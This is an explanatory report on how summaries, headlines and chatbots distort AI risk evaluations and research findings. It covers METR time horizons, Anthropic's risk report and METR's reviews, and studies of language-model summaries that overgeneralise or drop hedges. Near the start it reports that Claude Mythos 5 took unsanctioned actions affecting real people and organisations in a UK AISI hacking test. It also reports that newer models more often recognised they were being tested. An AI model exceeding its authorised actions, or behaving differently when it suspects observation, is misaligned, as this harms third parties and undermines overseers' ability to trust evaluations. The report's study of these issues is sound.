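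The UK AI Security Institute's own tests produced a much higher rate. The institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be between about 11% and 35%. It also applies only to these test conditions, because the exercise called for hacking and the safeguards on Anthropic's generally released models were off. But this time the harm was real, so a headline that left out the test conditions would be correct that it had happened but would mislead readers about how often it happens.

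*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the institute later replayed the scenario with newer Claude models. These models attacked less often and more often said that they were being tested. The lower rate may therefore mean that they behave better in general, or only that they behave better when they suspect a test.

### "AI can now work for five hours"

METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produces what may be the field's most widely quoted measurement, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and AI research, then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the task length at which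 the curve crosses 50%.

A simple version of such a curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + *t*/*h*),

where *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the model's horizon. (METR's curve has a second parameter, for how steeply success falls off.) For a model with a horizon of four hours, this gives:

| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
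| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

A writer could accurately call this a four-hour model, or a one-hour model by the stricter standard of 80% success. If the work has to succeed 98% of the time, the figure falls to about five minutes. A similar choice of standard may explain why the International AI Safety Report said AI agents could "reliably" do half-hour tasks while its press release mentioned "multiple hours".

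#### How people misread it

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes enthusiasts citing METR's chart as proof that machines will soon match most human skills, and worried observers citing it as a sign of the apocalypse. It also recalls that an article in MIT Technology Review called the chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". One of the measure's main authors had already listed what it doesn't show, in a note on its limitations from METR (2026). These are some of the claims that the note rules out:

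- "The model can work on its own for four hours." The hours are a person's. The model usually finishes much faster.
- "It can take over any task shorter than that." It still fails on many of them, and some tasks need near-perfect reliability.
- "It has a four-hour horizon at everything." For tasks that involve looking at a computer screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. The author put one model's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes.
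- "The horizon has doubled, so AI can do twice as much of the work." The remaining failures may be more complicated, and take people longer to fix.

As The Star points out, the chart also has no data on how many jobs AI will displace or how likely AI is to take over.

Headlines tend to make the time horizon look far more precise than it is. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a roughly elevenfold range. The author reported having "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the last.

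The AI critic Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the value of a 50% success rate depends on who checks the output. The same measurement can therefore be described as "transformative" or "a disaster". Suppose an engineer gives a model ten tasks that would each take four hours, spends half an hour checking each result and redoes the five that failed. The work then takes 25 hours instead of 40. If the results go straight to customers instead, five of the ten are faulty.

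#### What the chart does support

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes a more basic criticism, that the tasks are contrived and the human times come from a very small and biased sample. Such errors matter more for any single horizon than for the trend. If METR's estimate of every human time were twice the true value, every horizon would also be twice as long as it should be, but the horizons would still double at the same pace. METR's note therefore stands by the long-run trend of one doubling every six or seven months, but concedes that errors in the longest tasks, most of which no person has timed, could distort the apparent speed-up in 2025.

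Quoting the long-run trend as the current pace can even understate progress. In the nine months after METR published the method, horizons grew about sixfold. Doubling every six or seven months would have multiplied them by 2.4 to 2.8. Some of the difference could be noise, because the intervals are wide.

The measure has also begun to run out of difficult tasks. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities were "getting harder to measure". If a model succeeds at nearly every task in the test, its horizon is somewhere beyond the longest tasks, and the curve can't place it exactly. A news story that gives a precise number of hours for one of the newest models is therefore more likely to mislead than a similar story was in 2025.

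### "Low"

A risk report can also reduce the results of many tests to a single word. In August 2026 Anthropic rated as "low" the risk that misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers don't want, could lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) takes more than fifty pages to reach this overall assessment. Its argument has eight main claims, for example that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to do serious harm undetected) and that unknown severe misalignment across all contexts is very unlikely. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thought catastrophic harm only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It also warned that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

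Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) was accurate, because the rating had risen from "very low" in February. A headline saying that the risks were still low would also have been accurate, and Axios gave both facts in its second paragraph. Neither headline could convey how sure Anthropic was. The company wrote that it was "less confident in this assessment" for Model 2, an unreleased model, than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. An IPCC report would put the confidence level next to the finding.

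Axios' headline also mentioned the rising risks alongside the decision not to release Model 2, so a reader could easily assume that the risks were the reason for the decision. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), a summary labelled as AI-generated, said explicitly that Anthropic would not release the model "due to" increased concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity. But Anthropic had told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them.

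Most coverage led with the misalignment rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argued that the most serious disclosure was in the section on chemical and biological weapons. Someone who read only the other stories could have learned the exact rating without hearing about the missing filters.

#### How METR could agree and object

In October METR reviewed the section on misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk as of July had been low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's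 methods would detect a higher risk.

One reporter could therefore have written "METR agrees that Anthropic's AI risk is low" and another "METR calls Anthropic's risk report inadequate", and both would have been right, because the first headline is about the conclusion and the second is about the argument for it. Similarly, someone can find an engineer's report on a bridge's steel unconvincing but still believe the bridge will hold because no heavy lorries use it.

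How long a verdict stays true depends on the reasons for it. Suppose a company puts the chance that its model is dangerously misaligned at 1%, and the chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe at 10%. A reviewer trusts the training less and puts the chances at 10% and 1%, respectively. (These figures are invented, and real assessments are less simple.) Both multiply to a risk of 0.1%, so the reviewer agrees with the company's overall estimate, but for different reasons. If the company then builds a more capable model, and both now put the chance that it could cause a catastrophe if misaligned at 50%, the company's overall estimate rises to 0.5% and the reviewer's to 5%.

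"METR agrees" would have been the more misleading of the two headlines, since most readers would take it as an endorsement of Anthropic's safety work. It also omits the period the review covered, which ended three months before publication, so a reader in October would assume the verdict applied to October's models. A headline could easily include both halves of the finding: "METR agrees AI risk was low, but credits weak models, not safeguards".

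Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as fairly lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions and no conclusions changed. Material missing from the public version of the report led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so careful readers of the public version could have been more reassured than METR was.

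#### A verdict without its evidence

METR has repeatedly accepted a conclusion while criticising the argument for it. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", though it found parts of the argument weak. In May, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from that model automating research, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own evaluations. METR also found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no".

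In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These two conclusions support different headlines, and the next review of Anthropic's evidence on automated research, in November, could do the same.

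METR published a broader assessment the same day, for which Anthropic had given it extensive private data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to list the important kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. The assessment adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to put it together.

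A reporter can't check a summary of such an assessment against the full evidence. That kind of check revealed every other case of drift in this report. Cotra (2026), who has worked on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, because outsiders who see only an overall judgment can't tell a careful investigation from a friendly one. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and thinks that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie but shouldn't have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions. Outsiders still have to trust that judgment on the redacted evidence in the November assessment.

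## Do summaries written by AI keep the caveats?

Most people don't read long reports, and some now ask a chatbot what is in them. A news story reaches thousands of readers, so someone may notice a mistake, as the IPCC's authors did with the 2025 deadline. A chatbot writes a new summary for each person who asks, and the report's authors never see it, so they can't correct its mistakes.

According to *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, about 7% of people, and up to 15% of those under 25, use AI assistants for news. Just over a third of UK adults told the BBC that they completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries.

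A chatbot may also have only a paper's abstract to work from if the full text is behind a paywall. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) tested one model and found that in some fields it usually rated a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion. Similarly, a chatbot that has only a report's executive summary can't restore a condition that the summary left out.

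### Broader claims than the paper made

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The originals were 200 abstracts, half from medical journals and half from general science journals, and 100 full medical articles. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a text as generalised if any of its claims about results did one of these things:

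- described a whole category of people or things without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- used the present tense, which extends a result beyond the people in the study
- recommended an action

The original text was the standard, so a summary could be generalised and still be true.

One abstract, about women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk of type 2 diabetes". ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk of type 2 diabetes". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, which turns a result about the women in the study into a general claim about such women. But the change from "was associated with" to "lowers" matters more, because it presents a correlation as a cause, as press officers often do.

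Other changes in the count are much smaller. DeepSeek changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a sentence about weight-loss surgery, but kept the comparison and the type of patient. Few readers would believe anything different as a result. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, calls the study careful but recommends some scepticism about its conclusions, and notes how specific its definition of overgeneralisation is.

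In the general science journals, 88 of the 100 original abstracts were already generalised, so the summaries could hardly add to the number. The medical abstracts are a better test:

| Text | Generalised, simple request | Generalised, when told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
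| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Even Claude 2 changed the scope of some claims. Across all 200 abstracts, it broadened 10 and narrowed 13, so the totals barely changed.

Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that the cause is training on human ratings, because raters may prefer confident answers. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests another cause, that models interpret unquantified statements more broadly than the scientists who wrote them intended.

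Asking for accuracy made most models overgeneralise more often. Peters and Chin-Yee cautiously compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant. Length could also be part of the explanation. A summary counted as generalised if it contained even one broad claim, so an instruction that produced longer summaries would raise the rate even if the average sentence was no broader.

#### The comparison with human writers

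Medical experts had also summarised the 100 full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. Their summaries were not significantly more generalised than the articles. The models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than the experts' to contain broad generalisations, according to the abstract of Peters and Chin-Yee's paper.

That figure, 4.85, is an odds ratio, so the ratio of the percentages is smaller, as it was for the health press releases. The paper also describes LLaMA 3.3's summaries as 39 times more likely to be generalised than the abstracts, but the percentages in the table make them about four and a half times as likely. The comparison with *Journal Watch* can't show whether chatbots exaggerate more than press officers do, because experts write *Journal Watch* for other experts.

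News coverage of the study also misstated its findings. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* said that chatbots produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, but the study measured how broad the conclusions were, not whether they were accurate. PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse* described summaries as "up to 73% more likely" to be generalised. But 73 is the difference in percentage points between LLaMA 3.3's summaries (93% generalised) and the abstracts (20%), so those summaries were 365% more likely to be generalised.

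### Answers about the news

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union tested answers to questions, a different task from summarising a document. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers. These are the shares with a significant problem:

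| Problem | Answers affected |
|---|---|
| Any of the five kinds | 45% |
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |
| Opinion not kept apart from fact | 6% |

The remaining kind was editorialising, meaning that the assistant added a point of view that its source didn't contain.

A claim with a sourcing problem may still be correct. Often readers just can't check it, because the link is missing or leads to the wrong page. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, and the other three assistants in 15% to 24%, yet all four had significant accuracy problems at nearly the same rate, between 18% and 22%. The wording of the questions may have made Gemini's sourcing look worse. Each question included a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and Gemini often named the broadcaster without linking to it.

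The German broadcaster DW, which took part in the study, reported that assistants "misrepresent news content 45% of the time". This wording counts sourcing problems, such as a missing link, as misrepresentation. The published rates imply that between 20% and 45% of answers had a significant problem other than sourcing.

Some of the accuracy and opinion errors are of a kind that also occurs in summaries of risk reports. Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history, but its source was an interview with a Czech politician. Gemini wrote that a new British law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, but the law banned selling and supplying them.

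The BBC/EBU report also compares the BBC's results with those from six months earlier. The share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, though the methods changed slightly between the rounds. The broadcasters have a stake in the subject, since assistants may draw readers away from their sites, but they published many of the answers they rated.

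More recent systems do well on plain facts, but a system can pass factual tests and still drop a caveat such as "probably". Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 questions based on the same day's BBC reporting, and the best answered over 90% of the multiple-choice versions correctly. In one error described in Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, a BBC Hindi article gave India's share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, but a chatbot answered 10% after finding an English-language site with a figure of 10–12%. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, found that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by foreign governments, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

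### What newer models do to "may"

Developers have since replaced the models in both 2025 studies. The best evidence on later ones concerns certainty. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, gave models 397 single-sentence scientific findings to rewrite as news. This is how often the largest model they tested from each of three companies changed the certainty:

| Model | Made the finding sound more certain | Made it sound less certain |
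|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |

Belem and colleagues describe a general bias towards greater certainty, but GPT-5.4 tended towards less certainty on this task. It did mostly raise certainty when paraphrasing sentences from radiology reports. In news stories written by people about the same kind of findings, certainty changed in 24% of cases. Belem and colleagues warn that this isn't a controlled comparison, since the journalists had other information and aims.

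Smaller models also worked on 500 whole abstracts, which is closer to summarising a report. Of the claims they kept, between 15% and 25% changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. People had checked these longer comparisons less thoroughly than the single sentences.

Repeated rewriting can make claims sound increasingly certain. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20% sounded more certain after one round and 40% after five. The same might happen to a finding that passes from an AI-written summary to an AI-written article and then to a chatbot's answer. With the scientific findings, though, most of the change came in the first round.

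*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested summaries of hospital records, where "possible pneumonia" may call for another scan and "pneumonia" for treatment. With a plain request, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 50% of the marked medical statements, and 46% of those still had the original level of certainty. The summaries therefore included about 23% of the marked statements with their certainty unchanged (0.50 × 0.46). With an instruction to preserve uncertain statements, the two rates rose to about 62% and 63%, and the combined share to 39%. More than a third of the marked statements were firm denials, such as "no evidence of pneumonia", so these figures don't measure hedges alone.

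Given a plain request, the three models turned 38% to 42% of the statements they kept into definite assertions. This is more worrying than dropping statements, which is normal in a summary. The summaries scored about 82% on a standard measure of similarity to the original with or without the extra instruction, so that measure would not have revealed the difference.

#### Do instructions help?

Both 2026 studies found that instructions help somewhat. Belem and colleagues told models to keep the meaning, invent nothing and preserve the level of certainty. In news rewriting, the share of sentences that changed in certainty fell from 64% to 42%. Only the instruction about certainty removed the tendency towards stronger claims. The request in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, "do not introduce any inaccuracies", may have failed because it didn't mention scope or certainty. But the studies used different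 models and measures, so the wording may not be the reason.

The studies also disagree about temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend setting it to zero, which greatly reduced broad generalisations in their tests. Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of zero led to more changes in certainty in every model they tested. Both results could be right, because a summary can preserve the scope of a claim but drop the word "may".

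These experiments used research findings and hospital records, so the rates might be higher or lower for AI risk reports. A study by Jackson and colleagues, cited in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), gives some reason for concern because it found that models were less likely to explain probabilities in more severe scenarios.

Specialised systems may do better than general chatbots. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) reports that experts preferred literature reviews by OpenScholar, a system designed to avoid invented claims, to those by PhD students and postdocs. But their preference doesn't show that OpenScholar's reviews kept the caveats.

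### Using a model to check a summary

A model can also compare a summary with its source and flag the sentences that differ. Belem and colleagues built such a checker from GPT-5.4 mini. They show it the original and the rewrite without saying which is which, ask which sounds more certain, and then ask again with the order reversed. If the two answers disagree, they count the pair as a tie.

They tested the checker on 240 pairs of sentences that 129 people had also judged. The people agreed only weakly, scoring about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The checker's judgements correlated at 0.47 with the group's average, compared with 0.34 for a typical person's. The checker was therefore at least as good as a single human reader, though single readers are not very reliable at this task.

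Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate the certainty of 500 medical statements on a five-level scale, and it was right 78% of the time. It did best on firm denials and worst on "possible", which it had trouble distinguishing from neighbouring levels such as "probable". Since the same model had preserved certainty less than half the time when summarising, Du and colleagues think it can recognise uncertainty but prioritises short, fluent text. If so, a separate check of the finished summary could catch some of the lost caveats.

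Missing conditions need a different test from missing hedges. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a study of error detection, includes test texts full of narrow claims, such as a 12% rise in the use of digital advice among retail clients in one region in one quarter. A summariser might leave out these conditions and report only that use rose 12%. GPT-4.1 checks the claims in each summary against the source.

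A checker that is right most of the time can still produce mostly false alarms. In an invented example, a summary has 60 sentences, six of which overstate the report, and a checker catches 80% of the overstatements but also flags 20% of the accurate sentences. It would flag about five of the six overstated sentences and about 11 of the 54 accurate ones. An editor would have 16 sentences to review instead of 60, but deleting every flagged sentence would remove about twice as many accurate sentences as overstated ones.

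The result also depends on which text the checker compares with the summary. If a chatbot repeated the UN panel's claim of a tenfold increase in the speed of materials discovery, a checker who used only the executive summary would find no error. The checker would need page 23 of the report, where the tenfold increase is in data rather than speed.

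## Which practices keep a summary faithful?

Anyone who wants to check the UN panel's claim about materials discovery must first find the passage behind it, and the executive summary gives no page or section number. Adding one would be easy. It is one of seven practices that could prevent drift or limit the damage, though the evidence for most of them is thin:

| Practice | Drift it mainly addresses | Evidence that it works |
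|---|---|---|
| References to the full report | Wrong quantities, lost conditions | Recommended |
| Sign-off by the authors | Technical errors | Observation, with mixed results |
| Reporting checklists | Missing samples, settings and comparisons | Observation in medicine; recommended for AI |
| A list of what the report doesn't show | Results that spread beyond their sample | Recommended, with some support from observation |
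| Testing drafts on readers | Correct words that create wrong beliefs | Recommended; experiments show the need for it |
| Outside review of the unredacted report | One-sided selection | Observation of a few cases |
| Prompt public correction | Repetition of a mistake | Observation of its reach; experiments on trust |

"Recommended" means that people advise the practice but there seems to be no study of whether it reduces drift.

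### References to the full report

Writers can make a summary traceable by following each sentence with the number of the report section that supports it, as the IPCC does. An editor can then compare the two passages to check that they give the same quantity, conditions and degree of certainty. A writer who can't find a supporting passage has to cut the sentence or add the evidence to the report.

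Citing the section behind each claim catches mistakes that people make while condensing. To add "section 2.6" to the sentence on materials discovery, someone would have had to open that section, where the tenfold gain is described as one in "data throughput". They might also have noticed that the same North Carolina paper is both reference 115 and reference 178 in the United Nations report, so a reader who saw the claim in sections 2.6 and 3.2 could think that two studies supported it.

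The nearest thing to experimental support comes from *How to Communicate Science* (2024), a review of 171 publications on written science for adults, which recommends including citations. The experiments it covers measured outcomes such as understanding, trust and engagement, but didn't test whether texts with citations were more faithful to their sources.

References probably don't make a summary much harder to read. Mach and colleagues excluded them when measuring the readability of IPCC summaries, reasoning that readers don't process them as normal text. The main drawback is the time they take the editor. At five minutes a sentence, checking a 60-sentence summary would take five hours.

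### Sign-off by the authors

Someone who did the research may notice errors that an editor would miss, such as the wrong comparison group. Authors check for such errors at the IPCC's approval meetings. For a press release, sign-off usually means that a scientist reads and approves the draft.

Having scientists approve a summary isn't enough to keep it faithful, since scientists had approved the exaggerated British press releases of 2011. Researchers may like a flattering account of their work, or check a draft for false statements without noticing what it leaves out.

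Researchers can also introduce confusion themselves. In NC State's press release on the self-driving laboratory, the paper's corresponding author, Milad Abolhasani, explains that the system takes a reading every half second, so it gets 20 data points instead of one from ten seconds of reaction. The calculation behind the tenfold figure used one reading every half-minute. Abolhasani may have been describing how fast the sensors work, but a reader would think the tenfold figure came from the half-second readings.

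Under a stricter sign-off, the author would write the supporting page number beside every claim, and both the senior scientist and whoever made the measurement would have to approve the text. This takes longer, which matters when a press office wants to publish on the same day as the journal. The closest randomised test is the trial of suggested wording for health press releases. The suggestions changed few releases and had small effects on the news.

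### Checklists and lists of limits

Medical journals have a checklist for summaries of randomised trials, called CONSORT for Abstracts. It lists what an abstract should include, such as who took part, what the treatment was compared with, how large the effect was, how precise the estimate is and what harms occurred. Even an editor who doesn't know the subject can easily spot a missing item. Abstracts have tended to include more of the items at journals whose editors enforce the list. But an abstract can include every item and still give the most flattering result too much prominence.

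AI developers have a newer checklist for the reports themselves. In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), McCaslin and colleagues set out 28 criteria, in six categories, for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They also give examples of good reporting. They wrote the checklist because system cards often don't give outsiders enough information to judge how good a test was. It also helps summaries, because a summariser can't preserve a condition that the report never stated.

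*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three system cards from spring 2025 with the STREAM reporting standard. All three came out before STREAM, so the comparison can find gaps in reporting but can't show whether developers who use the checklist write better reports. STREAM's first version covers only chemical and biological tests, not tests for blackmail or sabotage. Filling in the checklist takes staff time, and some of the details could be sensitive.

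A list of what the report *doesn't* show warns readers about mistakes they are likely to make. METR's note on the limits of its time horizons is a good example. In the UN panel's executive summary, the only such caveat is a sentence saying that it doesn't aim to cover every opportunity and risk, which describes its scope but doesn't warn readers against any particular conclusion. The panel discusses gaps in the evidence, but not until section 4.1, near the end of the document.

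The health press releases offer some support for such lists. News stories almost never explained whether a study could show cause and effect unless the release had done so, and even then most didn't. A list also adds only perhaps a hundred words, though it becomes useless if lawyers fill it with disclaimers that would fit any report.

### Testing drafts on intended readers

Writers can test a draft by giving it to a few people like its intended readers, taking it away, and asking what they now believe. For the UN panel, one question might have been, "How much faster do AI systems discover new materials?" An answer of "ten times" would have revealed the problem, because the correct answer is that the report doesn't give a figure.

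Writers can misjudge how well their caveats convey uncertainty. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) gave people short news stories about official figures. One story covered a fall of 116,000 in British unemployment, though the true fall could have been anywhere from 17,000 to 215,000. Readers who saw "an estimated 116,000" considered the number no more uncertain than those who saw "116,000". The word "around" also made no difference to how uncertain readers considered a figure in a story about migration.

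A small test can find most common misreadings. If one reader in five would misunderstand a sentence, the chance that at least one of ten testers will misunderstand it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. With five testers, it is 67%. Small tests will often miss rarer misreadings. Testing also adds a few days to the schedule and risks a leak. The officials willing to help may be better informed than the summary's eventual readers.

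### Outside review and correction

Suppose a company runs 20 safety tests and describes 12 of them in its public report. An outsider can compare the summary with those 12, but can't tell whether the results of the other eight contradict it. A reviewer who sees all 20 can check this and report any contradiction, if the company doesn't control what the reviewer publishes.

The evidence for this practice comes from a few cases, such as METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, in which information in the internal version left the reviewers less reassured than the public version would have. Secrets may leak, and reviewers who depend on a company for access may go easy on it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* says that developers already share many details of their tests with outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes, and argues that publishing more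 would allow a wider range of experts to suggest improvements.

A good correction changes the original page, gives the date and the old wording, and goes to people who have repeated the error. Corrections rarely reach everyone. People kept using the 2025 deadline for peak emissions after the BBC had explained the mistake. The UN panel has an unusually good opportunity to correct its work, because it plans to update the report throughout the year instead of waiting for the next edition.

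Two experiments suggest that a correction does less harm to an organisation's reputation if the organisation was open about its uncertainty from the start. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues showed 800 people an invented statement in which a health authority reported no link between a new vaccine and inflammation of the heart muscle. Stating uncertainty in the announcement protected the authority against a loss of trust when the finding changed. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a similar result from Batteux and colleagues. Trust in a government representative generally fell when a vaccine turned out to work less well than the representative had said, but it fell less among people who had first received an uncertain message.

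### Do caveats cost trust?

Many scientists and press officers fear that admitting uncertainty makes them look incompetent. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, people read about unemployment in Britain, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only the figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000") or a vague statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

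These are the pooled effects from the four online experiments, compared with giving the figure alone. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary:

| Outcome | Numerical range | Vague statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.15 means that a random reader who saw the range would trust the figure less than a random reader who saw the plain version about 54% of the time. The share would be 50% if the range had no effect, and it is about 65% for the vague statement. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the figure.

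The fifth experiment took place in a story about unemployment on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Some of the 1,531 people who answered the survey had seen a rate of 3.9%, and others had seen "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Those who saw the range found the figure slightly more uncertain, but didn't trust it or the statisticians any less. The respondents had chosen to take part, and most already thought well of the statisticians.

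A small fall in trust in the figure can be justified. Someone who assumed that the unemployment figure was exact, and then learns that it could be off by 71,000, should rely on it a little less. Halving or doubling the range made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the figure was, which is more worrying. They noticed the uncertainty but couldn't tell whether it was large, so a summary may have to explain what the range means.

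#### Later tests

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the Covid pandemic. Everyone read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a vague statement lowered it by 0.26. The vague statement also lowered trust in the source by 0.12 points, but the range had no significant effect on it.

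Risk reports are often about the future, and Kerr and colleagues also tested forecasts, with 2,309 people in Britain. Some read an estimate of current daily Covid deaths and others a forecast for the following week, with a range of 371 to 1,081 around a central figure of 591. The range didn't significantly reduce trust in either number, but the vague statement reduced it by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the two were pooled.

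*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Twenty-three of the studies found no clear effect either way. Most of the studies used invented communicators, so the results may not apply well to an organisation that people already like or distrust.

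An average near zero can also hide effects that cancel out. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) report in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* that the effect on trust varies with how well the evidence fits what readers already believe. Van der Bles and colleagues looked for a similar pattern with their migration story but did not find one. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but a range or a vague statement of uncertainty affected their trust in much the same way as everyone else's.

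The effect of admitting uncertainty on credibility also depends on the kind of uncertainty. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025), which covers 43 articles, found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly increased credibility (by 0.09 standard deviations), while uncertainty about whether experts agree had a small negative effect (−0.12). It may also help if the researchers raise the limits themselves. In an experiment by Jensen, described in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, people found both scientists and journalists more trustworthy when news stories attributed more of the uncertainty to the scientists who had done the work.

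Overall, giving a numerical range reduces trust slightly or not at all, so a writer who has one should use it instead of a phrase like "there is some uncertainty". But many of the caveats in AI risk reports concern how realistic a test is or how good the evidence is, and have no number attached. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* notes that little is known about how people respond to uncertainty that is hard to quantify, so the results for ranges may not apply to these caveats.

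### Do caveats cost attention?

Expressing uncertainty probably makes people less likely to share a message on social media. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, used software to score the wording of more than 2 million Twitter (now X) posts about research. People shared the more uncertain posts less often. In an experiment, participants also said they were less willing to share the more uncertain versions of messages that an AI model had written.

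One of the posts scored as very certain claimed that a vaccine study "proves that there is no need" for a second booster. Attention does little for a risk report if getting it requires claims like this. Suppose a post that includes the finding's condition reaches 1,000 people, and 800 of them understand the finding. Without the condition, the post might reach 1,200 people but leave nearly all of them with a false belief.

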